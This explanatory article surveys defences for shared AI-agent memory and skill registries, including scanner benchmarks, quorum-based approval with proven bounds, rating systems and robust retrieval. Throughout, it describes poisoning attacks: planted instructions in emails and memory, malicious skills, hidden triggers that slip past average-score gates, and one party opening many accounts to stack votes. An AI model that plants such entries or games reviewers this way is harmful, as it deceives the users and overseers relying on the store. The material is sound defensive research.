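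Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 cases. Sixty were traps, such as corrupted tool results or late writes, and 30 were legitimate tasks that an overcautious system would block. They also tested it on 56 harder cases, which often combined several faults. The table shows the share of cases that each agent handled correctly with MemTX and with the best of eight alternatives.

| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best alternative | 56 harder cases: MemTX | 56 harder cases: best alternative |
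|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% | 82.2% | 87.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1% | 67.8% | 51.8% | 44.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4% | 83.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2% | 81.1% | 91.1% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 92.9% | 76.8% |

In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only method that never led any of the five models to take an irreversible action based on a wrong value. With GPT-5.5, the method that had narrowly beaten MemTX on the 90 cases led to such an action in a quarter of the episodes.

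These results make MemTX look somewhat better than it is, because Li and colleagues wrote the test cases around the failures it was built to stop and reimplemented the rival systems themselves. Removing any one of conflict handling, permission inheritance or repair after a withdrawal lowered its score by about 11 points. The evidence check, which an attacker could get past by declaring high confidence, had no measurable effect on safety, even when the researchers lowered the threshold until no record could fail it.

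Two kinds of harder case exposed gaps. In one, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. Every model failed every such case under every method, because the check only inspects links that the writer declares. In the other, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent tried again from a fresh snapshot that already contained the rival value. The write therefore no longer counted as late, and the decision depended on authority instead. A false record can also pass all four checks if it is about something the store has never covered, because it conflicts with no existing record.

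Records can also become wrong without anyone contradicting them. If a traveller's destination changes, an old train recommendation becomes useless even though no later message mentions the train. Xiong and colleagues tested such cases with an agent that rejoins a team after the rest of the team has changed the plan. Their reimplementation of MemTX scored 27 to 62 percent across three models, while their own method, which rechecks old records when the agent returns, scored 52 to 89 percent. In a smaller comparison, a system called CUPMem, which reworks the memory at each write, scored 81 percent, against 59 for their method and 30 for MemTX, but it used four times as many tokens as their method.

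The order of the checks also matters. MemClaw rejects near-duplicates immediately but looks for contradictions only after storing a record. Two notes that give different values for the same setting are worded almost identically, so the duplicate filter can discard a correction before the contradiction check runs. In Margalit and colleagues' test, the filter rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because the test sentences were so repetitive. In all 90 cases where both contradictory notes passed the filter, the service correctly marked the older one as outdated. A coordinator should therefore compare the values in two records before comparing their wording.

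### Scanning skills

Skills also need a scan for harmful code and instructions. *MalSkillBench* compared ten scanners, two of them in two modes each, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills and ran each one in an isolated environment to confirm that it behaved as intended.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
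| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with language model) | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (static) | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor (static) | 18.6% | 5.7% |
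| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% |

False alarms matter more in a registry than in this benchmark, where about half the skills are malicious. In the largest scans of public registries, about 0.3 percent of skills were malicious, or 300 in every 100,000. At the rates in the table, Sentry's full scanner would catch 295 of those 300 but also flag more than 23,000 harmless skills, so only about one alert in 80 would be genuine. VirusTotal would raise only about 100 false alarms but miss 235 of the 300 malicious skills.

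Scanners disagree partly because they look for different evidence. Static scanners search for known patterns, such as a suspicious download command. Scanners with a language model also assess the skill's purpose. As a result, they catch more attacks but often flag ordinary skills that must install helpers or ask for access tokens to do their advertised task. Attacks written purely as instructions are harder for most scanners to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99 percent of attacks in code but 75 percent of those in instructions.

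A scanner's ranking also depends on the test. On the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* took from real registries, VirusTotal caught 87.9 percent instead of 21.6 percent. Most of those skills delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81 percent of them. VirusTotal detects such malware almost every time, but it caught only 9 percent of the real skills that stole credentials. A registry that tested scanners only on past attacks would choose one that works well against a few prolific attackers.

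Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, measured how much scanners disagree about skills in public registries. Scanners flagged between 3.8 and 41.9 percent of skills. These figures come from two registries, but Cisco's scanner flagged similar shares on both (16.7 and 14.0 percent), so much of the range reflects differences between scanners. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those had only one alert, and all five flagged only 33.

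The researchers then had a language model compare flagged skills with the rest of the code project they came from. Of 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, only 15 (0.52 percent) still looked suspicious. This figure does not measure how many malicious skills the scanners missed. Two people examined 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless, which supports the view that most alerts were false. The extra check costs about one cent per skill. But an attacker can write a convincing project around a malicious skill, or copy a real project, as the TrojanPony campaign did.

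Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned repositories. A stranger could have registered the old owners' account names and replaced the contents. A registry can prevent this by scanning each version, storing the copy it scanned, and serving only that copy.

Newer scanners may raise fewer false alarms. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, use a second model to review each suspected problem. This model must quote the passage where outside content can control the agent and explain how the result exceeds what the user authorised. On a sample of 1,000 skills from *MalSkillBench*, their scanner caught 91.0 percent of the malicious ones and flagged 1.2 percent of the benign ones. At those rates, if 300 of 100,000 skills were malicious, nearly one alert in five would be genuine. The researchers tested their own scanner, and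 attackers have had little time to adapt to it.

Even a perfect scan of each skill on its own would miss dangers that arise only when skills are combined. One skill might back up a user's passwords to a shared folder, while another uploads the folder's recent contents to get help with a fault. Each has a legitimate purpose, but together they can publish the passwords. Gandhi and colleagues found two unsafe combinations among 1,587 skills from popular code projects. In sandbox tests with planted instructions, agents carried out the harmful sequence in 2 to 7 of 12 runs, depending on the model and the combination. A coordinator therefore needs to check a new skill together with those already in the library.

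### Running code and recomputing outputs

Code is easier to check than notes because a coordinator can run it and compare the results with the expected ones. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler in a shared repository over two weeks in early 2026, at a cost of nearly $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, worked on its own copy of the repository, merged in the others' changes and uploaded the result. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines, could build Linux for three types of processor, and passed 99 percent of most standard test suites.

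Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He argues that the tests must be nearly perfect, because agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so he set up automatic tests to prevent this. To save time, each agent could run a fixed random sample of 1 or 10 percent of the tests. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered everything.

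Building Linux was harder to test because it was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. The test program compiled a random selection of the Linux files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the result failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down further. Few shared stores have such a reference. A consortium of banks, for example, has no equivalent of GCC for checking whether its rule for escalating an application is correct.

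The tests also left a lot unchecked. The compiler's output ran more slowly than GCC's did with all optimisations switched off. For one part of the Linux start-up process, the compiler called GCC instead of doing the work itself. Carlini, who used to test companies' software for security holes, worries about programmers releasing code they have never personally verified. These agents all worked for one person and had no reason to cheat. A malicious contributor could write code that passes every test but misbehaves on an input the tests don't include. If contributors can edit the tests as well as the code, passing them is even weaker evidence that the code is safe to accept.

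Running a skill in a sandbox has similar limits. When *MalSkillBench* ran its generated skills, attacks in code typically left seven traces, such as changed files or network connections. Attacks written as instructions left no such trace, so a language model had to judge the agent's behaviour. About a quarter of the generated instruction attacks did not work when run. Some may have been bad attacks, but an agent can also ignore an instruction in one run and follow it in the next, so one harmless run is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

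Contributors may also send text that a model has produced, such as worked solutions for training. The coordinator must then check whether an unfamiliar computer ran the agreed model or a cheaper substitute. In TOPLOC, a method the company Prime Intellect introduced in 2025, each worker sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with the text. The coordinator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints. This is much faster than generating the text again, because a model can process an existing text's words in parallel. Prime Intellect used TOPLOC to train its language model INTELLECT-2 with help from computers outside its control. A match is good evidence that the agreed model processed the text, but the text can still be wrong. The method also requires the coordinator to have the model's weights, which rules out most closed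 models.

### Measured gain on held-out tasks

The most direct test of a note or rule is whether an agent does better with it. In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang and colleagues propose a gate that each bank can run on tasks it has held back for the purpose. The bank tries the shared items one at a time and keeps an item $z$ only if

$$\hat U(A \oplus z) - \hat U(A) \;\geq\; 2e, \qquad e = \sqrt{\frac{(m+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\eta)}{2\,n_{\text{val}}}}$$

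Here $A$ is the current agent, $A \oplus z$ is the same agent with the item added, and $\hat U$ is the average score on the held-out tasks, between 0 and 1. The bank tests $m$ items on $n_{\text{val}}$ tasks and accepts a probability $\eta$ that the guarantee fails. With 10 items, 500 tasks and a 5 percent failure probability,

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{11 \times 0.693 + 2.996}{1000}} \approx 0.103$$

so an item must raise the success rate by about 21 points, or at least 104 more successes in 500 tasks.

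The threshold is twice the error bound $e$ because the score with the item may be up to $e$ too high and the score without it up to $e$ too low. A smaller measured gain could be due to error alone. The bound also has to hold for every combination of accepted items that the bank could end up with. Ten items allow 1,024 combinations, which is why $e$ grows with $m$. If the bound holds for all of them, no accepted item lowers the agent's true average score. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the final agent is at least as good on average as the original.

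| Items tested | Held-out tasks | Required gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 13 points |
| 10 | 500 | 21 points |
| 40 | 500 | 35 points |
| 10 | 5,000 | 7 points |
| 10 | 50,000 | 2 points |

This test is hard to pass for an agent that already works well. With 10 items and 500 tasks, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time cannot accept anything, because even a perfect score would raise its success rate by only 20 points, which is too little to pass. Testing all ten items as one bundle lowers the threshold to 13 points, but a harmful item can then get in alongside useful ones. The proof also requires held-out tasks that are independent of the items and of the starting agent, so once the results have shaped the agent, the bank needs new tasks for the next batch.

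The gate protects only average performance, so a poisoned item can pass if its benefits are common and its harm is rare. Suppose a skill raises success by 25 points but wrongly approves one type of company that appears in 1 of every 10,000 applications. A test of 500 random tasks has only about a 5 percent chance of including such a company. Even if one appears, a single failure lowers the measured score by 0.2 points, and the skill still passes. The guarantee still holds because the bank's average performance has improved, but the bank would wrongly approve about 100 companies in a million applications. An attacker could also choose a trigger that never occurs in honest applications, such as the name of a company it plans to register, which no number of ordinary tasks would reveal.

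The gate also rejects useful notes about rare cases. If only 1 percent of applicants come from the country whose registry drops the second surname, a note about it cannot raise overall success by more than one percentage point. A bank could test the note on those applicants alone, where the gain might be large enough to pass. This doesn't work for a hidden trigger, because only the attacker knows which cases to collect.

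## Approval by several agents, and reputation

A coordinator can combine reviewers' scores for a note with a robust rule such as the median, which it can't apply to the notes themselves because two notes have no midpoint. A fixed scale also limits each reviewer's influence. If seven reviewers score a note for safety from 0 to 10, one of them can move even the mean by at most about 1.4 points.

Reviewers can also approve or reject an entry, or rate it after using it. Either method helps only if most reviewers can recognise a bad entry and the reviewers are separate parties with different blind spots.

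### Panels of model judges

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question in parallel and separate evaluators score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. Every evaluator receives all the scores and independently computes the geometric median for each answer, and the answer with the highest result wins. The system has no leader that could delay the process or push through a weak answer.

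DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 hard exam questions correctly. The paper gives 64 for a system that needs a two-thirds vote on one leader's proposal and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. For both voting systems, the paper assumes that the leader always proposes the weakest answer that could still pass, so these scores are close to a worst case for voting.

A further test on one question combined eight honest evaluators with a growing number of dishonest ones that gave full marks to a corrupted answer and zero to the rest. An honest answer won with six dishonest evaluators present but lost with seven, although honest evaluators still outnumbered them eight to seven. The corrupted answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. Honest evaluators disagreed widely about ordinary answers, giving one correct answer total scores ranging from 19 to 100.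 A wrong answer came fourth out of ten.

*RoPoLL* tested panels of three judges, drawn from 13 open-weight models, on answers that people or GPT-4 had already scored. In one test, the researchers replaced 30 percent of the judges' score sheets with random extremes on a scale from 0 to 4. Combining the panel's scores with the mean gave a typical error of about 1.45, compared with 1.18 for the geometric median. A single model about 18 times the size of the whole panel had an error of 1.55 when the same share of its scores was bad.

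The geometric median of three judges' scores can withstand one bad score but not two. If each score has a 30 percent chance of being bad, at least two of the three are bad 22 percent of the time. This helps explain the results of a more extreme test, in which 40 percent of scores could be arbitrarily large. The mean's error reached 4,951 and the geometric median's reached 9.2, more than twice the width of the scale. Simply checking that scores were within the permitted range would have removed most of that error. With no bad scores added, the geometric median was only slightly less accurate than the mean, with an error at most 6.4 percent higher.

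### Reviewers who share mistakes

A larger panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of $N$ judges have a correlation of $\gamma$ with each other, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}$$

independent judges would. *RoPoLL* measured average correlations between judges' scores of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third. At 0.49, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, ten are worth 1.8, and no panel, however large, is worth more than about 2. At 0.71, the limit is 1.4.

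Those correlations may overstate the problem, because competent judges also agree when one answer really is better. But the paper also measured how often two judges were both close to the reference score. On two of the benchmarks, the correlations on this measure were 0.45 to 0.53, so the conclusion hardly changes. The judges came from several companies, and agents running on the same model would probably share even more mistakes. Twenty approvals from such agents may be worth little more than one. A different kind of check, such as human review or a test run, is likely to add more than another language model.

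### A gate that shows the exact text

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that turns individual approvals into shared trust. To protect a single user, the system first treats everything from outside, including all tool outputs, as untrusted and keeps it away from the main agent. The agent receives only a handle, a label that reveals nothing about the content. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory and returns more handles.

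When the agent tries to use one of these items, PerMIT opens a confirmation gate that shows a reviewer, either the user or a language model, the exact text, its source, the user's original instruction and the tool that would receive the text. If the reviewer approves, PerMIT makes a trusted copy of exactly that text for that tool. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to a relative. If the memory contains a planted instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the reviewer sees that instruction instead of a phone number.

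Jiang and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that a value can reach a sensitive tool such as email only if the user typed it or a reviewer approved it for that tool. The proof covers interactions of any length, but not the quality of the reviewer's decisions. An approval also outlasts the task that prompted it. Someone who approves an account number for a payment tool has approved it for later payments too, whatever their amount or purpose.

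Tests of the gate used poisoned emails that enter an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. No attack succeeded across four main models and three kinds of language-model reviewer. However, a gate that approved everything let through only 0 to 10 percent of attacks, so most failed regardless of the reviewer's judgment. The model reviewers also rejected 8 to 32 percent of harmless requests.

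### From one approval to many

PerMIT signs and logs every decision at the gate, so an approval can also count as an endorsement of a shared entry. Promotion works as follows:

1. Each identity can endorse an entry at most once. The endorsement applies to the exact text and to one tool.
2. Once the entry has $N$ endorsements for a tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and other users can use it with that tool without reviewing it.
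3. A valid rejection freezes promotion and puts a warning on the entry. Users can still approve it for themselves.
4. The next $k$ eligible users who need the entry, and have not judged it before, form a panel. If $m$ of them accept it, promotion resumes. If enough reject it, PerMIT removes it from the shared candidates.

The experiments used an endorsement quorum of 10 and a panel of 31. Clearing an entry required 20 acceptances, and removing it required 12 rejections. A full panel always reaches a decision, because 31 verdicts must include at least 20 acceptances or at least 12 rejections.

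Without the freeze, an attacker could get a poisoned entry past a simple count of approvals by showing it to more reviewers. If honest reviewers miss a poisoned entry 40 percent of the time, 100 of them will give it about 40 approvals. In the simulations without a dispute process, promotion became almost certain as more reviewers saw the entry. With the freeze, each new reviewer is also another chance for a rejection.

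Tying endorsements to exact text also protects against attackers who build trust in a harmless skill and later add malicious code, because the altered skill is a new entry with no endorsements. But a skill that downloads its instructions from elsewhere could still change its behaviour while its text stays the same.

These settings are too demanding for a small group. In a consortium of 20 banks with one vote each, if one bank publishes a note and another rejects it, at most 18 are left to sit on a panel. They could remove the note but never clear it. A note about a registry that drops the second surname would never reach ten endorsements if only a few banks needed it. Each bank could still approve the note for itself, so the note could still be used, but it would not benefit from the quorum.

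### The bound on promoting a poisoned entry

Jiang and colleagues prove that the probability of promoting a poisoned entry in one attempt is at most

$$(1-q_{\text{pre}})^{N-f} + \sum_{h=m-f_s}^{k-f_s}\binom{k-f_s}{h}(1-q_{\text{pan}})^h\, q_{\text{pan}}^{\,k-f_s-h}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Endorsements needed for promotion | 10 |
| $f$ | Identities the attacker ever controls | 2 |
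| $f_s$ | Attacker's identities that qualify for the panel | 1 |
| $k$ | Panel seats | 31 |
| $m$ | Acceptances needed to clear an entry | 20 |
| $q_{\text{pre}}$ | Chance that an honest reviewer at the gate rejects the poisoned entry | 0.6 |
| $q_{\text{pan}}$ | Chance that an honest panel member rejects it | 0.6 |
| $h$ | Honest panel members who accept it | 19 to 30 |

The quorum term, $(1-q_{\text{pre}})^{N-f}$, is the probability that the poison is promoted without a dispute. The attacker supplies two of the ten endorsements and needs all eight honest reviewers to miss the poison. At an accuracy of 60 percent, the probability is $0.4^8$, or 0.066 percent. At 50 percent, it is $0.5^8$, or 0.39 percent.

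The sum is the panel term, which covers a poisoned entry that someone disputes but the panel clears. The attacker casts one vote to accept, so for the entry to clear, at least 19 of the 30 honest panel members must also accept it. The sum adds the probabilities that exactly 19, exactly 20, and so on up to all 30 of them do.

| Reviewer accuracy | Quorum term, $N=10$ | Quorum term, $N=20$ | Panel term |
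|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 0.066% | Below 0.00001% | 0.83% |
| 70% | 0.007% | Below 0.00001% | 0.016% |

The panel term does not contain $N$, so a larger quorum cannot reduce it. At 60 percent accuracy, doubling the quorum lowers the total bound only from 0.90 to 0.83 percent, while raising accuracy to 70 percent lowers it to 0.02 percent. Enlarging a very small quorum helps more. With a 40 percent catch rate at the gate and 60 percent on the panel, raising the quorum from 3 to 14 lowers the bound from 61 to 1 percent. In a simulated community of 120 users, this added only 0.64 approvals per user on average.

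The panel can also remove a good entry by mistake. If $p_b$ is the chance that an honest panel member accepts a good entry, the probability of wrongful removal is at most

$$e^{-2\delta^2(k-f_s)}, \qquad \delta = p_b - \frac{m}{k-f_s}$$

With $p_b = 0.9$, this gives 3.8 percent, and the researchers' more exact calculation puts the risk below 1 percent. Requiring fewer acceptances to clear an entry would protect good entries better but also clear more poisoned ones.

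An owner who uses the reviewers' average accuracy as $q$ in the formula will underestimate the danger. The proof requires $q$ to hold for the least reliable honest reviewers the attacker can reach, and to be the chance of catching an entry that all earlier reviewers have missed. If reviewers' mistakes are correlated, the eighth is likely to miss an entry that the first seven missed. If all reviewers make identical decisions, the chance that all eight miss the poison is 40 percent instead of 0.066 percent. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, correlated verdicts increased both wrongful promotion and wrongful removal.

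The bound also applies to each attempt separately, so at 0.9 percent, an attacker who submits 100 reworded versions could get up to 0.9 of them promoted on average. PerMIT limits how many entries each identity can submit in a given period, but a reviewer who missed one version will often miss the next.

Letting one panel judge an entry for every tool is another weakness. An attacker's account number is harmless in a search tool but dangerous in a payment tool. Honest panel members who need the number only for searches may clear it, which also lifts the freeze on promotion for payments. The entry would still need ten endorsements for the payment tool, but the panel would no longer provide the protection included in the formula.

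### Simulated attackers and live communities

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion promotion attempts using nine strategies, including resubmitting entries and disputing one's own, and none exceeded the bound. With up to 12 honest reviewers available, an attacker who withdrew an entry after its first rejection succeeded 43 times as often as one who kept showing it, and exposed it to about a seventh as many reviewers. The researchers chose the rates at which simulated reviewers caught poisoned entries, so these runs test the protocol's arithmetic, not the judgment of real reviewers.

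The researchers also let communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents build shared knowledge about telecom support without human help. Agents solved tasks, wrote down what they had learned, screened the notes for safety and privacy, and reviewed each other's entries. The researchers then gave new agents the confirmed entries and tested the agents twice on each of 24 held-out tasks. The table shows average completion scores with knowledge from the communities of 90 agents.

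| Model | No shared knowledge | All shared entries | Community-confirmed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.9% | 88.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.2% | 89.6% | 88.5% |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 100.0% | 96.9% |

Confirmed entries added an average of 13.6 points for Claude and 11.2 for Kimi across the four community sizes. GLM-5's gain of 0.5 points could easily be due to chance, and the model had little room to improve. In a separate test with longer runs, entries built by Kimi also raised the score of a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by 20 points.

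Unfiltered entries gave higher scores for all three models, because nobody was attacking and the filter held back useful notes. For Claude, the filter kept 48 of 71 notes. A store that faces few attacks may therefore lose more from a quorum than it gains. In a similar experiment on banking support, shared entries made no detectable difference, probably because the agents could already look up most of what they needed.

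The number of reviews per agent barely rose with community size. With Claude, the average went from 13.9 reviews per agent in a community of 24 to 14.3 in a community of 90, while the number of confirmed entries rose from 7 to 48. However, each model was run only once at each community size, and the community of 12 was too small for any panel to reach a decision.

The researchers submitted 12 harmful entries by hand, and none became community-confirmed. This is encouraging but doesn't establish a low success rate, since a true rate as high as 22 percent would still produce no successes in 12 attempts one time in 20. All the agents in each community ran on the same model, so an entry that exploited that model's blind spot might have fooled all of them. The harmful entries were direct injections, and nobody adapted them to what the live reviewers had accepted or rejected. Jiang and colleagues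 leave adaptive attacks to future work. This is the most important missing test, because an inconspicuous false exception, the kind that gets past transcript audits, could push $q$ close to zero and make the bound useless.

### Ratings that fade

PerMIT collects opinions of an exact text, usually before an agent uses it. Cairn, the public rating service run by Chard and colleagues, collects opinions of a tool, data source or agent after use. Rating after use suits things whose behaviour changes, such as a registry service that becomes unreliable. However, a good score can remain after a harmful change until new ratings arrive.

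Each rating has a score $s$ from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and a weight $w$, normally 1 for direct use and 0.5 for inspection only. Cairn keeps two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones, both starting at 1. When a rating arrives $\Delta t$ days after the last, Cairn first lets the old evidence fade and then adds the new:

$$\alpha \leftarrow 1+(\alpha-1)\,2^{-\Delta t/3} + ws, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 1+(\beta-1)\,2^{-\Delta t/3} + w(1-s)$$

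Evidence loses half its weight every three days. When an agent asks for a score, Cairn applies the fading up to that moment and calculates

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha+\beta-2}{\alpha+\beta+1}, \qquad \text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average experience and $c$ is the confidence, which grows with the amount of recent evidence. An unrated tool has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, which distinguishes it from a tool with many mediocre ratings. If it then receives the worst possible rating at full weight, $\alpha$ stays at 1 and $\beta$ rises to 2. This makes $\mu$ one third and $c$ one quarter, so the score is

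$$\tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 \approx 0.458$$

One hostile or mistaken rating therefore does little harm. Without further ratings, the score recovers to 0.486 after three days.

In simulations with honest raters, unreliable agents' scores came within 0.017 of their true success rates on average. Dishonest raters did little damage while they were a clear minority, but as their share approached half, the system abruptly began to condemn nearly all honest agents. An operator may therefore get little warning of the failure.

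How agents use the scores also affects how well the system can find liars. The measure, F1, combines the share of accusations that are right with the share of liars found. It was 1.00, the maximum, when agents chose partners at random, and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above a fixed score and confidence, because low-rated agents got no more work, and so no new ratings, while the old evidence counted for less over time. F1 does not measure harm to users, and blocking a liar may still protect them, but the store then loses its evidence for the block. One remedy would be to occasionally send blocked agents test tasks with known answers.

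Warnings are also harder to find than recommendations. Given a task description, Cairn listed the relevant tool among its first five results 65 percent of the time overall, but only 34 percent when most of the tool's ratings were bad. An agent should not take the absence of a warning as a sign that a tool is safe.

An agent can still learn more about a tool from a rating of its work than from its popularity. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent's average rating had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.03) or its karma (0.02), the site's reputation score. A second model largely agreed with the ratings, though two models can share a bias. Text under review can also contain attempts to manipulate the judge, so Cairn instructs its judge to give any such attempt a score of 0.

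### One party with many votes

Requiring approval from a majority of accounts offers no protection if one party can open as many accounts as it likes. Ten of the lowest possible ratings in quick succession would lower a new Cairn entry's score from 0.5 to 0.18. The formula ignores who owns the accounts behind the ratings, so only control over the keys can prevent this. An AI agent that can open accounts could run such an attack by itself, and several accounts making the same request may all belong to one agent.

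One remedy is to make identities harder to obtain by requiring a fee, a deposit or a check of official documents. In PerMIT's formula, the quorum term rises steeply with the number of identities an attacker controls. With a quorum of ten and reviewers who catch 60 percent of poison, it is 0.066 percent for two identities, 1 percent for five and 16 percent for eight. An attacker with ten identities can promote an entry alone. A fee that deters a prankster may not deter a criminal who expects to steal from thousands of users. PerMIT also requires identities to have a minimum trust weight before they can sit on a panel, which makes fake panel members harder to create than fake endorsers.

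Another remedy is to count one vote per owner. If a bank runs 50 agents, each with its own key, their approvals should count as one. Signatures alone cannot show who owns an agent, so the coordinator needs outside evidence, such as a banking licence or a contract. This is practical for a consortium but harder for a public registry, where many honest contributors prefer to stay anonymous.

A coordinator can also require approvals from different groups. PerMIT sorts identities into pools and, in the simulated settings, accepts at most five of the ten endorsements from any one pool. An attacker then has to get identities into at least two pools or persuade honest reviewers there. Grouping reviewers by owner alone would still leave shared blind spots, because two rival banks may rent the same model. To account for this, the coordinator would need to know which model each reviewer runs on, but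 a contributor running its own agent could misreport it.

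## Limiting the damage when an entry is read

A shared store will eventually accept some bad entries, however careful the checks and approvals. These entries do harm when an agent retrieves them. Agents normally put everything they retrieve into a single prompt, where one bad entry can override nine good ones. An agent can lower that risk by using retrieved entries differently, and the coordinator can repair the store after someone finds a bad entry.

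### Answering from separate groups of entries

An agent using the isolate-then-aggregate method answers a question several times, each time from a different part of the retrieved material, and then combines the answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up passages before answering. Its defence, RobustRAG, splits the passages into groups that do not overlap. With six passages in three groups of two, one malicious passage can corrupt only one of the three answers.

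The answers are still text, and two correct ones may be worded differently. RobustRAG can combine them in two ways. The first extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. The second builds the answer one token at a time. Each group of passages gives its own probabilities for the next token, and RobustRAG combines them before choosing. Text normally puts no cap on a group's influence, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so each group has a limited effect on the choice.

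Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers will be correct whatever the malicious passages contain. This guarantee covered 38 percent of the questions in RealtimeQA, a set about current events. Accuracy without an attack was 71 percent, compared with 69 percent for ordinary RAG. Actual attacks succeeded about 10 percent of the time, down from over 90 percent. The tests mostly involved one malicious passage among ten and used models that are now old. The method also requires useful passages to outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person could not tell from the passages which answer was right.

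### Random samples from a growing memory

RobustRAG was designed for a fixed collection of documents. An agent's memory keeps growing, and a patient attacker can add entries until every group contains one. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, adapts the method to this case:

1. The system ignores any entry without a valid cryptographic tag from the store's own server.
2. It retrieves the $m$ remaining entries most relevant to the question.
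3. It draws $k$ of them at random and has the agent answer from those alone. It repeats this $r$ times, with a fresh draw each time.
4. A model judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

The tag stops anyone who writes directly to the database, and it reduced the success of such attacks from 93–100 percent to zero. It does not stop a legitimate user, whose entries receive valid tags. The random draws limit the damage from those. If $t$ of the $m$ retrieved entries are bad, the probability that a draw contains none of them is

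$$p = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

and the probability that most of the $r$ answers are malicious is at most

$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil r/2 \rceil}^{r} \binom{r}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{\,r-i}$$

for an odd number of draws. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the agent believes every bad entry it sees.

Suppose an agent retrieves 20 notes, one of them poisoned, and answers from five draws of five notes. Each draw has a 25 percent chance of including the poisoned note, so $p = 0.75$. The attacker needs at least three malicious answers out of five, which has a probability of at most

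$$10(0.25)^3(0.75)^2 + 5(0.25)^4(0.75) + (0.25)^5 \approx 0.104$$

Sharma tested this on 15 invented questions about company policy, with 450 trials for each measured rate:

| Entries retrieved | Bad entries among them | Bound on attack success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
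| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The measured rates are close to the bound because the agent accepted most of the bad entries it retrieved. Keeping the bound near 10 percent takes about 19 retrieved entries for every bad one. An operator must therefore limit how many entries an attacker can write, and a per-user quota will not do that if the attacker can open more accounts. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one. In a more realistic test, an attacker who only asked questions got the agent to write the bad entries itself. SMSR reduced this attack's success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 percent.

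In the proof, an attack succeeds only if most of the answers are malicious, but the algorithm picks the most common of three labels. Two malicious answers, two correct ones and one labelled neither would tie. If the attacker won ties, the bound for one bad entry in 20 would be 37 percent. The system could avoid this by requiring a strict majority and otherwise giving no answer.

The labels are needed because a false claim tends to be worded the same way each time, while honest answers vary. In one run of 15 questions, the attacker won 93.3 percent of votes when identical wording was counted and 13.3 percent when labels were counted, using the same answers. But the result then depends on how accurate the judge is. A judge that could always recognise a malicious answer would make the vote unnecessary, so it is more realistic to use the judge to group answers that mean the same thing.

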